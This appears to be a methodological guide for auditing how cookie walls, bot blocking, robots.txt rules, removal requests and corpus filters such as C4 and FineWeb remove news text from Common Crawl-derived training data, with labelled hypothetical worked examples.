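Bot checks and block pages together outnumbered consent walls by more than eleven to one. So on an ordinary mix of sites, a successful capture without an article is much more likely to be an empty shell or a bot check than a consent page. The share of consent pages should be higher on a list of known cookie-wall sites, but nobody appears to have published that figure. Zhang made all the requests from one location, and requests from elsewhere might have returned more or fewer consent walls.

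Since consent pages are rare and varied, the auditor should sample at random from all of a site's successful captures, including those that look normal in the index. Reading only suspicious captures would show how often the auditor's suspicions are correct, but not how many consent pages the auditor overlooked.

Short text is the most useful single sign that a stored response lacks usable content. Zhang's best combination of simple rules flagged a page if it had fewer than 930 characters of visible text, if a link to an inner page had led to the home page, or if the page resembled the one the site returns for a made-up address. This combination found 86% of the responses without usable content and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones. Text length alone found 76%. A search for phrases typical of blocks and bot checks found only 6%, though it caught half of the bot checks. A trained text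 classifier found 91% but wrongly flagged 13% of the good pages.

These rates may not apply to consent pages, because only one of the 300 responses in Zhang's review sample was a consent wall. A consent page that names its advertising partners and describes each purpose could easily exceed 930 characters, and a complete news bulletin could be shorter than that. An auditor can use length to choose which pages to read first, but needs to read the text before deciding what a page is.

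Complete articles can contain consent wording, so the deciding sign of a consent page is consent wording without an article. One way to test for this is to remove the sentences about cookies, advertising and subscriptions and see what is left. Newspaper URLs often contain words from the headline, so it also helps to check whether those words occur in the remaining text.

Keywords used to find consent prompts must be in the site's own language. *Measuring Evolution of Cookie Dialogues* (Sizonenko, 2024) used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, to recognise cookie prompts on archived French pages, which avoids the need for a separate keyword list for each country. But such a classifier recognises a prompt whether or not there is an article beneath it, so the auditor still needs the second test to check for the article.

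### An invented newspaper, counted

Suppose the first query returns the following for zeitung.example. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

| Host | Status | Redirect target | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| www.zeitung.example | 302 | consent.zeitung.example | 5,400 |
| www.zeitung.example | 200 | none | 4,000 |
| www.zeitung.example | 301 | www.zeitung.example | 300 |
| www.zeitung.example | 404 | none | 200 |
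| www.zeitung.example | 403 | none | 100 |
| consent.zeitung.example | 200 | none | 5,400 |

Of the 9,400 successful captures for the whole domain, 5,400 are consent pages on the consent host, one for each redirected address, so the total would overstate how well the crawl covered the newspaper. The 100 responses with code 403 contain Cloudflare's block message, so the auditor records them as bot blocks.

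That leaves 4,000 successful captures on the main host. The digest query finds 600 with identical content. The auditor opens one and finds a consent page, which the newspaper's regional section sends without a redirect. The auditor then writes a rule for short pages with consent wording and no headline words, which flags another 150, and reads them all. Of these, 120 are consent pages, each with a time stamp that changed its digest, and 30 are genuine pages, mostly video captions.

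To check what the rules missed, the auditor reads a random sample of 100 of the 3,250 unflagged captures. Four are consent pages whose long lists of advertising partners put them over the length limit. At that rate, the rules would have missed about 130 consent pages among the 3,250.

Precision is the share of flagged pages that really are consent pages, and recall is the share of all consent pages that the rules flagged:

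precision = 720 / 750 = 96%

recall = 720 / (720 + 130) = 85%

The 600 identical pages inflate both figures because they were easy to detect. Without them, the wording rule has a precision of 80% (120 / 150) and a recall of 48% (120 / 250). It would miss about half of the consent pages on a site that puts a time stamp on each page, so the auditor should report the wording rule's results separately from those of the digest query.

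The recall estimate is also based on only four pages. The 95% confidence interval around 4 in 100 runs from about 1% to 10%, which means between 35 and 320 missed pages and an overall recall between 69% and 95%. Reading another 300 captures would narrow the interval considerably.

About 6,250 of the newspaper's 10,000 addresses led to a consent page, 5,400 through a redirect and about 850 directly. The uncertainty hardly affects this result, since using the limits of the interval instead of the estimate gives a total between roughly 6,150 and 6,450. Before describing these as missing articles, the auditor should check that the addresses belonged to articles and that the crawl does not hold the same text under another address, such as a mobile version.

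### Checking the rules by hand

A rule that works on known cookie-wall sites may fail on a whole crawl. For example, a rule might catch every consent page but also wrongly flag 1% of other pages. On a site where half of 10,000 captures are consent pages, it flags 5,000 correctly and 50 wrongly, a precision of 99%. If only 0.5% of the captures are consent pages, as in Zhang's data, it flags 50 correctly and about 100 wrongly, and its precision falls to 33%. The auditor should therefore measure precision again whenever the rule is applied to a different set of sites.

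Zhang's checks are a good model for cookie-wall audits, with some reservations. An assistant based on a language model reviewed 300 responses without seeing the automatic labels. The sample included flagged and unflagged responses from every kind of source, and Zhang weighted the results to match each group's true proportion. In the test data, the estimated share of successful pages without usable content fell from 25.5% with the automatic labels to 20.0% with the reviewed sample. A cookie-wall audit that reported only its program's count could be wrong by a similar margin.

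The weak point is that a human reviewer examined only 60 of the 300 responses. The reviewer agreed with the assistant on 47 of the 57 that could be decided, about 82%. After discussion, all ten disagreements were resolved in the assistant's favor. In six of them, the reviewer had judged the rendered page or the live site instead of what the plain HTTP client had received.

Cookie-wall auditors could easily make the same mistake, because an article that appears in their own browser may be missing from the capture. Reviewers should therefore label each page from the stored HTML alone and look at the live page only afterwards, to find the cause of any missing content. At least two people should label part of the sample independently, and the auditor should report how often their labels matched before they discussed them.

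Pages from one site also tend to succeed or fail together. In Zhang's test data, 35 of the 36 pages from the publisher mdpi.com were unusable, and removing them all lowered the automatic estimate from 25.7% to 22.7%. One newspaper with 5,000 consent pages could distort a cookie-wall audit far more. Zhang therefore calculated confidence intervals from repeated random samples of whole domains instead of single pages, and kept each domain's pages together when dividing the data into sets for writing and testing the rules. If a domain's pages were split between those sets, a rule that only recognised one publisher's consent page could still score well.

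The auditor should publish the crawl's label, the queries and the rules along with the results, and give precision and recall for each site or supplier of consent software where there are enough pages. Some captures will remain undecidable, such as a headline and two sentences that might be a complete bulletin or the visible part of a gated article. Zhang left six of these out of the calculation. If there were more, it would be safer to calculate the results twice, counting the undecided pages first as consent pages and then as articles.

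## Checking what extraction and filtering do to consent text

Even when CCBot captures an entire article, extraction and filtering can remove part or all of it, or leave consent wording mixed into the text. Searching a crawl for pages that contain only a consent prompt won't reveal these problems, so the auditor has to compare the text before and after each step.

### One article, step by step

Suppose an English-language newspaper publishes a short article about a library app, with a consent notice in the same HTML. The line, length and deduplication rules below come from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. Plain text conversion strips the HTML tags and keeps everything else, including the notice.

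```
We use cookies to show you personalised ads.
We and our 612 partners store information on your device.
Accept all
News Sport Weather
Council delays library app
The council has delayed its new library app until March.
A review found that the app had no privacy policy. Officials will write one.
Readers can still reserve books by phone. The desk opens at nine.
The app cost 40,000 pounds. A second review will follow in May.
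```

Main-text extraction is meant to keep the article and remove menus, buttons and footers. C4 was built without this step, from Common Crawl's ready-made text. Here the extractor removes the button and the menu but keeps both notices, because they look like ordinary sentences.

```
We use cookies to show you personalised ads.
We and our 612 partners store information on your device.
Council delays library app
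The council has delayed its new library app until March.
A review found that the app had no privacy policy. Officials will write one.
Readers can still reserve books by phone. The desk opens at nine.
The app cost 40,000 pounds. A second review will follow in May.
```

C4's line rules delete lines without closing punctuation, which removes the headline. They also delete any line that contains one of six phrases about site policies. The list includes "use cookies" and "privacy policy", so the rules remove both the first notice and the paragraph that explains the delay. The second notice contains none of the phrases and stays.

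```
We and our 612 partners store information on your device.
The council has delayed its new library app until March.
Readers can still reserve books by phone. The desk opens at nine.
The app cost 40,000 pounds. A second review will follow in May.
```

The length rule requires at least five sentences. The page has six, including the notice, so it passes unchanged. C4 then removes lines that are repeated across pages, keeping one copy. The notice about partners is on every page of the newspaper, so C4 deletes it from all but one.

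```
The council has delayed its new library app until March.
Readers can still reserve books by phone. The desk opens at nine.
The app cost 40,000 pounds. A second review will follow in May.
```

The remaining text looks like a complete article, but it no longer gives the reason for the delay. The page also barely passed C4's length check, which is repeated after deduplication. With one fewer sentence, it would have passed the first check only because the consent notice counted toward its length, and failed the second once the notice had been removed.

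### A match removes a line, not a page

The six phrases are "cookie policy", "privacy policy", "terms of use", "use cookies", "uses cookies" and "use of cookies". Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), who built C4, described their cleaning rules in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, but versions of the paper differ. One version lists the six phrases and states that any line containing one is removed, while another omits the rule.

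The copy of the code in Hugging Face's *Update files from the datasets library (from 1.9.0)* settles the question, because it skips only the lines that contain one of the phrases and drops the page only if too few sentences remain at the end. The limits also differ between versions of the paper. One gives three sentences per page and five words per line, and the other gives five sentences and three words. A Dutch adaptation of the code on Hugging Face uses the second pair, as does the example above. The paper describes deduplicating three-sentence spans, but the code compares whole lines.

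Some later tools do discard whole documents, which may have added to the confusion. One NVIDIA filter, which the company says it "adapted significantly" from C4, discards a document if more than 40% of its paragraphs contain phrases such as "terms of use" (*stages.text.filters.heuristic_filter*). An auditor therefore needs to know which implementation a corpus builder ran, because "C4 filters" could mean the original filters or an adaptation like NVIDIA's.

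Even C4's own rule can remove more than a sentence, because it removes whole lines. A line is the text between two line breaks, which on web pages is often a full paragraph.

### What FineWeb's tests measured

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of these steps in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They trained small models that differed only in their training data and compared the models' scores on standard benchmarks. Models trained on text that the researchers had extracted from Common Crawl's WARC files with trafilatura, an open-source extractor, scored clearly higher than models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text. The researchers also found too many menus and too much boilerplate in the ready-made text. They did not report how much of that was consent wording, or how much article text trafilatura removed by mistake.

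They then applied C4's rules to English text from the April 2019 crawl. The punctuation rule removed about 30% of the tokens. The policy rule removed less than 0.5%, so they did not train a separate model to test its effect.

That 0.5% leaves out articles that CCBot never received, because the filters could only count text that was in the data. It therefore doesn't measure the share of text lost to consent prompts. The crawl is also old, dating from less than a year after *Der Standard* introduced its cookie paywall.

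The figure also excludes leftover banners in other languages, because all six phrases are English and Penedo and colleagues had removed pages that their classifier did not recognise as English. Trafilatura, the quality filters and deduplication ran before the policy rule and had presumably already removed many notices.

Even for English, consent notices can appear on many pages while making up a small share of tokens. If one page in five carries a 20-word notice and the average page has 800 words, the notices make up only 0.5% of the text.

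### A cookie rule in a 2026 pipeline

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, report a more recent count from 10,000 WARC files of a 2025 crawl. Their pipeline deletes lines that contain typical phrases from cookie and GDPR notices. This removed 75.2 million tokens, which they give as 0.02% of the input. But the input included every language, and the language filter had set aside 81% of it before the cookie rule ran. Only about 42 to 51 billion tokens reached the line rules, so the rule removed between 0.15% and 0.18% of the text it could act on. (The range is wide because the published removals don't add up to the published total.)

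The next stage probably matters more for news. It discards any document that has lost more than 5% of its words to the line rules. A 30-word consent notice is enough to get any article of fewer than 570 words discarded, even though the line rule has already removed the notice. This stage discarded 6.5 million documents, about 15% of those that reached it. They averaged 460 tokens, compared with 990 for the documents that were kept.

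Those losses come from eleven kinds of line rule, including ones for menus and sharing buttons, so we can't tell how many were due to consent text. But the mechanism puts short articles at a disadvantage. An auditor could measure the cookie rule's effect by switching it off and counting how many documents that previously failed the 5% check now pass.

### Consent text in other languages

English phrase lists miss most notices in other languages. The table applies C4's six phrases to invented notices with typical wording.

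| Language | Notice | Phrase matched |
|---|---|---|
| English | We use cookies to personalise ads. | "use cookies" |
| English | We and our partners store information on your device. | None |
| German | Wir verwenden Cookies, um Anzeigen zu personalisieren. | None |
| Dutch | Wij gebruiken cookies om advertenties te personaliseren. | None |
| French | Nous utilisons des cookies pour personnaliser les annonces. | None |
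| Italian | Utilizziamo i cookie. Leggi la nostra cookie policy. | "cookie policy" |

The Italian notice matches the list only because it uses an English term. The list misses the second English notice because that notice never mentions cookies, so a list can be out of date even in its own language.

Builders do not always fix this when they adapt the code. The Dutch script on Hugging Face keeps the six English phrases and adds two Dutch ones, "elementen ontbreken" ("elements are missing") and "deze printversie" ("this print version"). Neither concerns consent, so the Dutch notice in the table would pass the policy rule. The punctuation rule would still remove buttons and other labels that don't end in a full stop.

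Counting repeated lines avoids the need for translation. To build *FineWeb-zhtw*, a corpus of Traditional Chinese, Lin, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) removed a line from the beginning or end of a document if it occurred more than 100 times in one crawl. This would remove a fixed banner in any language but keep a sentence about cookies in the middle of an article. It would miss notices on sites with fewer than 100 captured pages and notices whose text varies, for example because it includes the current number of advertising partners.

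Consent text can also change the language that a filter assigns to a page. Gowtham and colleagues describe a document with 400 bytes of English and 600 bytes of French. Their classifier scores the whole document at 0.70 for English, above the threshold of 0.65, so it stays in the English corpus. A short French article under an English consent notice could also end up in the English corpus, and would then be missing from a French corpus built from the same crawl. C4 reduces this risk by detecting the language after cleaning.

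The choice of extractor may also affect languages unequally. On one set of WARC files, Gowtham and colleagues obtained 35% fewer English tokens with trafilatura than with Resiliparse, but 51% fewer tokens across all languages. Trafilatura may remove more boilerplate from non-English pages or more of their real text, and token totals don't show which. An auditor working on German or Dutch should therefore compare both extractors' output with hand-marked articles in that language.

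### When phrase rules delete real writing

C4's rule doesn't distinguish a privacy notice from an article about privacy. A report on a fine for a misleading privacy policy would lose every paragraph that contains "privacy policy", and might then be too short to pass the length rule.

C4's filter can also delete lines from articles on unrelated subjects, because it matches the phrases anywhere in a line, even inside longer words. "In terms of user experience" contains "terms of use", and "because cookies burn quickly" contains "use cookies", so C4 would delete both lines. Requiring a word boundary on each side of the phrase would prevent these errors, but the filter would still remove real writing about privacy.

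It is unclear how much real writing the policy rule has deleted, but C4's separate blocklist of offensive words shows that such losses can be uneven. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. The blocklist discards whole pages, removing about 28.5 million documents, or 7%. The policy rule removes far less, but its mistakes probably affect journalism about technology, advertising and law the most.

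An auditor can test this on "en.noclean", the 2.3-terabyte uncleaned variant of C4 on Hugging Face. The auditor can run only the policy rule on a sample of it, draw 200 of the deleted lines at random, and label each as consent text, other boilerplate or real writing. If 30 of the 200 are real writing, the estimated share of real writing among deleted lines is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. News sites need a separate sample because they are likely to have more articles about privacy than the average site.

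Position on the page may help to separate consent notices from article text about privacy. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.modifiers.string.c4* documents a phrase remover with an option called "remove_if_at_top_or_bottom". If the option works as its name suggests, it should leave most paragraphs in the body of an article intact, but an opening paragraph about a new privacy policy could still be removed.

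### Deduplication of repeated consent text

Line-by-line deduplication, as in C4, removes a repeated notice from all articles but one, whatever the language. FineWeb instead compares whole documents. It splits each document into overlapping sequences of five words and computes 112 hash values from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values agree in at least one group. If s is the share of their sequences that two documents have in common, as in Zhang's similarity score, the probability of a match is

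1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 77% at s = 0.75 and 5% at s = 0.5.

Two different 600-word articles with the same 60-word notice have an s of about 0.04, so FineWeb would almost certainly keep both, along with both copies of the notice. Short texts with long prompts are more likely to be removed. Suppose a newspaper sends CCBot a 40-word summary of each article, followed by a 150-word consent prompt. Two such pages have an s of about 0.65 and a 35% chance of matching. FineWeb also joins matches into clusters, so if page A matches B and B matches C, it keeps only one of the three. Most of a thousand such pages would probably end up in one cluster, and FineWeb would delete nearly all of their summaries.

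Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each of their 96 crawls separately, because deduplicating across all of them barely improved the models. One newspaper's consent page could therefore survive up to 96 times, once per crawl, and checking a single crawl would not reveal the repetition.

Gowtham and colleagues delete a paragraph if more than 80% of its word sequences have occurred before, and drop the whole document if enough of its paragraphs are duplicates. This removes repeated notices from long articles, but it might also delete a two-paragraph news item that appears under four paragraphs of consent text. To find such cases, the auditor should save each cluster's size and addresses before the duplicates are deleted.

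### Counting losses at each stage

C4's code already counts how often each rule fires, but only for the whole corpus. Breaking these counts down by domain and language is a small change. The code counts each deleted line only under the first rule it breaks, and the punctuation rule runs before the policy rule. A notice without a full stop is therefore counted under the punctuation rule, so the policy count understates how much consent text the pipeline removed. Running each rule separately on the same input measures its full effect.

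The auditor should label each page with a domain and language at the start, based on what is known about the site, and keep those labels throughout. If a language detector relabels pages after cleaning, a page can move from one language's count to another's and look as if it was lost.

The unit should also stay the same throughout the pipeline. Lin and colleagues report removals in documents up to the language filter and in bytes afterwards, so no single quantity can be followed from start to finish. Tokens are a poor unit for comparing languages. For one extractor, Gowtham and colleagues report 279.5 billion tokens in one place and 504.5 billion in another, from the same number of files in the same crawl. The English counts differ by only 7%. They don't explain the gap, but a change of tokenizer could produce it, since some tokenizers split non-English words into many more pieces than others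 do. Words work well for European languages, and characters are safer for comparisons with Chinese or Japanese.

In the following invented example, an auditor tracks 1,000 article pages from each of two newspapers through a pipeline that uses C4's line rules and FineWeb's deduplication. The auditor has separated consent text from article text by marking lines that contain consent wording and recur across a newspaper's site, and has checked a sample by hand.

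| After this stage | German article words | German consent words | English article words | English consent words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text conversion | 500,000 | 60,000 | 500,000 | 60,000 |
| Main-text extraction | 475,000 | 30,000 | 475,000 | 30,000 |
| Line rules | 470,000 | 29,000 | 451,000 | 6,000 |
| Length rules | 460,000 | 28,000 | 440,000 | 5,500 |
| Deduplication | 450,000 | 27,000 | 430,000 | 5,400 |

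The two newspapers had the same amount of consent text, but the line rules removed 48,000 words from the English one and 6,000 from the German one. These totals don't measure how much consent text each newspaper had, and half of the words removed from the English newspaper came from articles. The German newspaper kept more of its journalism, but consent text makes up 5.7% of what remains, compared with 1.2% for the English one.

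At every stage, the words removed and the words kept should add up to the words that entered. Each percentage also needs a stated base, because the same removal can be 0.02% of a pipeline's input but nearly ten times that percentage of the text that reached the rule that removed it.

Averages by language can hide a newspaper whose article text was all removed. If 99 German newspapers of equal size lose 2% of their article words and one loses all of them, the average loss is only about 3%. The auditor should therefore list the domains with the largest losses at each stage and read some of the deleted text from each.

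## Separating cookie walls from other reasons for missing sites

A newspaper with a cookie wall can be missing from a corpus for some other reason. *Le Monde* has a cookie paywall, with a second paywall behind it on some articles. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) that its robots.txt file allows OpenAI's crawlers but disallows other AI crawlers. Tobitt reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) that *Le Monde* is also on Common Crawl's public list of publishers that have asked to be left out. An auditor who found none of its recent articles in a corpus would have several possible explanations, in addition to chance and filtering.

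### Robots.txt rules

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but CCBot obeys it. If a site disallows CCBot, CCBot never requests its articles, so the crawl contains no responses from them for an auditor to read.

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites in Google's Chrome data. Of these sites, 9.5% disallowed CCBot and 10.6% disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot, while only 4.0% disallowed Google's search crawler. The most popular sites were stricter, and 25.2% of the top thousand disallowed GPTBot.

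They also examined 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, had graded for accuracy and political slant.

| Outlets | Share disallowing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| All rated outlets | 34.2% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

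These rates are for GPTBot, but an audit of Common Crawl needs the rates for CCBot, which can differ, as *Le Monde* shows. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, tracked CCBot using the Internet Archive's old copies of robots.txt files. The share of reputable news sites that disallowed CCBot entirely rose from 4.8% in September 2023 to 32.8% in January 2024 and 48.3% in May 2025, when the share among misinformation sites was still only 3.1%.

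*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) first showed how quickly sites were restricting AI crawlers. It covered the sites behind three corpora made from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens came from sites that fully disallowed at least one major AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the figure was 5% to 7%, and for news sites among the largest sources it was nearly 45%, up from 3% a year earlier.

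These figures indicate what a later crawl might lose, since C4 dates from 2019 and still contains the newly restricted text. They also count a site as restricted if it disallows any one of the crawlers. Among C4's largest sources, sites disallowing OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, and sites disallowing Common Crawl supplied 13.3%. Longpre and colleagues also found that 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling, but most crawlers don't follow such terms, so the terms are a poor explanation for a missing page.

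The newest figures for Germany come from *Who sets the consent signal?*, for which Lawenda (2026) crawled every German domain that Common Crawl had recorded over three months. Only 0.70% of the reachable sites had opted out of AI training, but the share was 31.3% among the 131 that ranked in the world's top 10,000. Cookie paywalls are also most common on popular German sites, so opt-outs and cookie paywalls will often occur together.

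An opt-out from AI training does not always stop CCBot from fetching a site. For many Czech and Slovak online shops, the shop software presets a robots.txt line that opts their text out of training but still lets crawlers fetch it. An auditor therefore has to look for rules that apply to CCBot.

Lawenda also shows why the list of sites to audit should not come from Common Crawl. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 2.75% of the reachable sites missing from Common Crawl's records blocked CCBot, compared with 0.35% of those in the records. A list drawn from those records would miss many of the sites that robots.txt rules had removed.

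### Reading an old robots.txt file

Publishers often change their robots.txt files, so the auditor needs the copy that Common Crawl saved during the crawl under audit. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains how to read these files under RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard. If a group of rules names CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, that group applies instead of the rules for all crawlers. Within the group, the longest rule that matches the address applies, and "Allow" overrides "Disallow" if the matching rules are equally long.

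Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may fetch everything if the request for the file returns a status code in the 400s, and should fetch nothing if the code is in the 500s. Of the 600 start-up sites that Mehri and colleagues tried, seven returned 401, 403 or 429. These sites count as unrestricted under the standard, but a firewall may have been blocking the researchers' program. If a firewall also blocked CCBot, the refusals should appear among the stored responses for the site's pages. A code in the 500s is harder to interpret, because the crawler should stay away even though the publisher may not have written a rule against crawling.

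Another 11 sites returned an HTML page instead of a robots.txt file. A server-side consent gate that covers every address could cause this, and there would then be no rules for CCBot to follow.

### Why the fall in highly rated news is not proof

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for an effect on training data by comparing a 2020 release of FineWeb with one from 2025. The share of tokens from sources rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

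Blocking could explain a fall of that size. If the 48% of reputable news sites that disallowed CCBot in May 2025 had supplied 48% of the highly rated text, losing them would have reduced 0.46% to about 0.24%. But that calculation assumes that sites that block CCBot supply as much text, on average, as those that don't, and a match between the two figures wouldn't show that blocking caused the fall.

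The comparison uses one release from each year, and Common Crawl's choice of pages varies between crawls. A share can also fall because other kinds of text have grown. Both releases exceed 170 billion tokens, but without their exact sizes we can't tell whether the amount of highly rated news also fell. Bot blocking and removal requests also increased in those years. Most importantly, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not compare the outlets that blocked CCBot with those that didn't. If blocking was the cause, the amount of text from each blocking outlet should drop soon after its robots.txt file changed, while the amount from similar outlets with unchanged files should hold steady. Common Crawl's stored robots.txt files would make this test possible.

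The paper introduces a related result with the words "Without inferring causation". The share of FineWeb tokens from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025, a relative increase of 12%. The discussion section instead gives increases of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing ones, comparing the periods before and after 2023. The paper does not explain why these increases are so much larger, so the partisan figures need particular care.

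They also found that in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value, more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that by August 2025 barred CCBot from those pages. Yet the share of FineWeb that met the educational standard rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Either other sites have replaced the lost text, or the educational score does not reflect the loss.

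We can't learn much about cookie walls from any of this, because FineWeb is in English and Media Bias/Fact Check mostly rates English-language sources, while the known cookie paywalls are mainly German.

### German text in Common Crawl

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the languages in a random billion-token sample of a September 2025 crawl with those of the million most popular sites. German pages were over-represented in the crawl.

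If cookie walls or anything else had removed a large part of all German text, we would expect German to be under-represented in the crawl. Its over-representation is therefore evidence against a large overall loss, but it isn't conclusive. A popularity list counts each site once, while a crawl can take thousands of pages from it, so German could be over-represented because German sites have more pages.

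The comparison can't rule out serious losses among German news sites, because these sites are too small a part of the total. If German made up 6% of a crawl's text, and 2% of that German text came from articles behind server-side gates, losing all those articles would lower the German share only from 6.0% to 5.9%. The researchers analysed languages and topics separately, so they had no figure for German news. An auditor would need to count German news articles directly, starting from a list of outlets compiled without using Common Crawl.

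### Bot blocking

A site can allow CCBot in its robots.txt file and still refuse the crawler's requests. Ansar and colleagues found that at least 1.68% of sites did so in late 2023. More recently, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* reports that 88% of the refusals its researchers received while posing as AI companies' page fetchers had no matching rule in robots.txt.

News sites often block crawlers with both robots.txt and a firewall. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested the home pages of 2,877 reputable news sites under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and 486 of the sites refused both. Of those, 230 also disallowed both crawlers in robots.txt. If such a site treats CCBot the same way, CCBot will obey robots.txt and never send the page request that the firewall would refuse.

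As a control, the researchers requested each page under a neutral name at the start and end of the test, and dropped any site whose response to that name had changed. This removed sites that had gone offline or had begun to refuse them for other reasons. But testing under a borrowed name exaggerates blocking. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* reports that a vendor's real fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to an imitation of it. Sites could also tell the real CCBot from an imitation, because Common Crawl publishes its IP addresses.

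A refusal saved in a crawl may not show who issued it. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports that 103 of 110 blocked sites on the network of Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web pages, returned nothing that identified a bot-detection vendor. A bare 403 page could therefore be the result of bot blocking, but it is not enough to prove it.

### Removal requests

Publishers can also ask Common Crawl to leave them out. In September 2024, Rights Alliance announced that Common Crawl had agreed to stop copying Danish media sites (*Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses' content*, 2024). A year later, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing its Opt-Out Registry, a list of the legal requests it had received. According to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*, the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN announced in November 2025 that Common Crawl was removing more than 2 million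 Dutch news articles at its request.

An auditor may misunderstand the word "removing". In a statement from the same month, Common Crawl said it can't edit published WARC files without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools and indexes. It said that a search with no results "reflects how indices are generated, not what is stored internally". The Dutch articles may therefore remain in old WARC files and in any corpus built before the request.

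The News Media Alliance, an American trade body, complained in its *Letter to Common Crawl 4.29.2026* (2026) that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for Common Crawl to delete their content. It demanded prompt removal on request and a ban on using the archive for AI, and attached a long list of sites to add to the registry. In June 2026 another American trade body, Digital Content Next, told Common Crawl to stop collecting its members' protected content and to remove what it already held. Tobitt reports that the Alliance's registry entry alone now covers more than 900 news sites.

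Most of the sites in the Alliance's letter are American and so unlikely to have a cookie paywall. But the Danish and Dutch requests, and *Le Monde*'s entry, show that removals affect European newspapers too. The registry records only requests, so an entry doesn't prove that Common Crawl had stopped visiting the site by a given crawl. The auditor should check whether captures stop after the date of the request.

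An empty index result is not evidence that CCBot failed to collect the articles if the crawl was made before a removal request. FineWeb-Edu records each text's URL and collection date, so finding one of the missing articles there would prove that CCBot had received it.

### Pages that CCBot never requested

Most pages are missing from any one crawl because CCBot did not get to them. Common Crawl put its list of known pages at over a trillion in 2025. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, about 0.2% of that number.

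Checking several crawls makes chance a less likely explanation for a missing page. In the model that Paris and colleagues use, each crawl samples a fraction c of live addresses, so T crawls in a row all miss a given live page with probability (1 − c)^T. With c = 0.4, six crawls would miss about 5% of live pages. But this assumes that every page has the same chance of being sampled in each crawl. Paris and colleagues found that the chances are uneven even outside the stable core of well-linked addresses, so some pages will be missing from every crawl.

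News sites seem to lose more pages this way than most sites do. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* estimates that each crawl it examined missed tens of millions of good pages whose addresses Common Crawl had. These pages were disproportionately on the sites of national and regional news publishers and scholarly archives. British sites, for example, accounted for 23% of the missed pages but only 6% of the hosts. The study does not separate the reasons CCBot missed a page, so some of this shortfall may be due to robots.txt rules or gates.

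The Host Index gives the number of known and fetched addresses for each host. If the fetched share is low, most of the site's pages are missing regardless of its consent settings, though a cookie wall may have contributed to the low share.

### Why news sites are hard to compare

An auditor who compares how much text is missing from newspapers with and without cookie walls will probably overstate the effect of the walls. Large newspapers with valuable archives and lawyers are probably more likely to have a cookie wall, and also to disallow AI crawlers, buy bot protection and send removal requests. If the auditor treats the whole difference as the effect of the walls, it will include text that is missing for these other reasons.

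Comparing only sites that admit CCBot and have sent no request removes part of the problem. But by May 2025 this would exclude about half of reputable news sites, and the rest may not be typical.

A crawl from 2022 or early 2023 offers a cleaner comparison because it contains many newspapers that had cookie walls but whose robots.txt files still allowed CCBot. Cookie paywalls date from 2018, and very few news sites disallowed CCBot before September 2023. The result would apply to the cookie walls of that time, and the auditor would have to argue separately that it still holds.

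### Assigning one cause to each missing article

Mehri and colleagues gave each blocked crawler on each site one category, using the first matching rule in a list they fixed before collecting the data. The same method suits missing articles. The auditor starts with articles that were online during the crawl and that a visitor could read without paying, then assigns each missing article the first cause in this table that fits.

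| Order | Evidence | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crawl holds the article, under any address, but the corpus does not | Later processing |
| 2 | The stored response is a consent page or a redirect to one | Cookie wall |
| 3 | The stored response contains a block message or a bot check | Bot blocking |
| 4 | The stored response is something else, such as a server error, an empty shell or a cookie test | Other response |
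| 5 | There is no response, and the robots.txt file from that crawl disallows CCBot for this address | Robots.txt |
| 6 | There is no response, the publisher's request predates the crawl, and captures of the site stopped after it | Removal request |
| 7 | There is no response, but the crawl holds other pages from the site and no rule or request applies | Not requested |
| 8 | Anything else | Unknown |

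Stored responses come first because they prove that CCBot requested the page. If CCBot received a consent page, robots.txt did not keep it away, even if the current file would block it. For the second row, the auditor should also confirm that the consent page is a cookie wall and not a prompt that lets visitors refuse without paying.

"Unknown" includes articles from sites whose robots.txt request returned a code in the 500s, articles that returned a bare 403 page with no sign of its origin, and articles from crawls whose index entries Common Crawl may since have hidden. The auditor should not divide these articles proportionally among the other causes, because the reasons evidence is missing may differ by cause. It is better to report the result twice, once counting none of the unknown articles as cookie-wall losses and once counting all of them.

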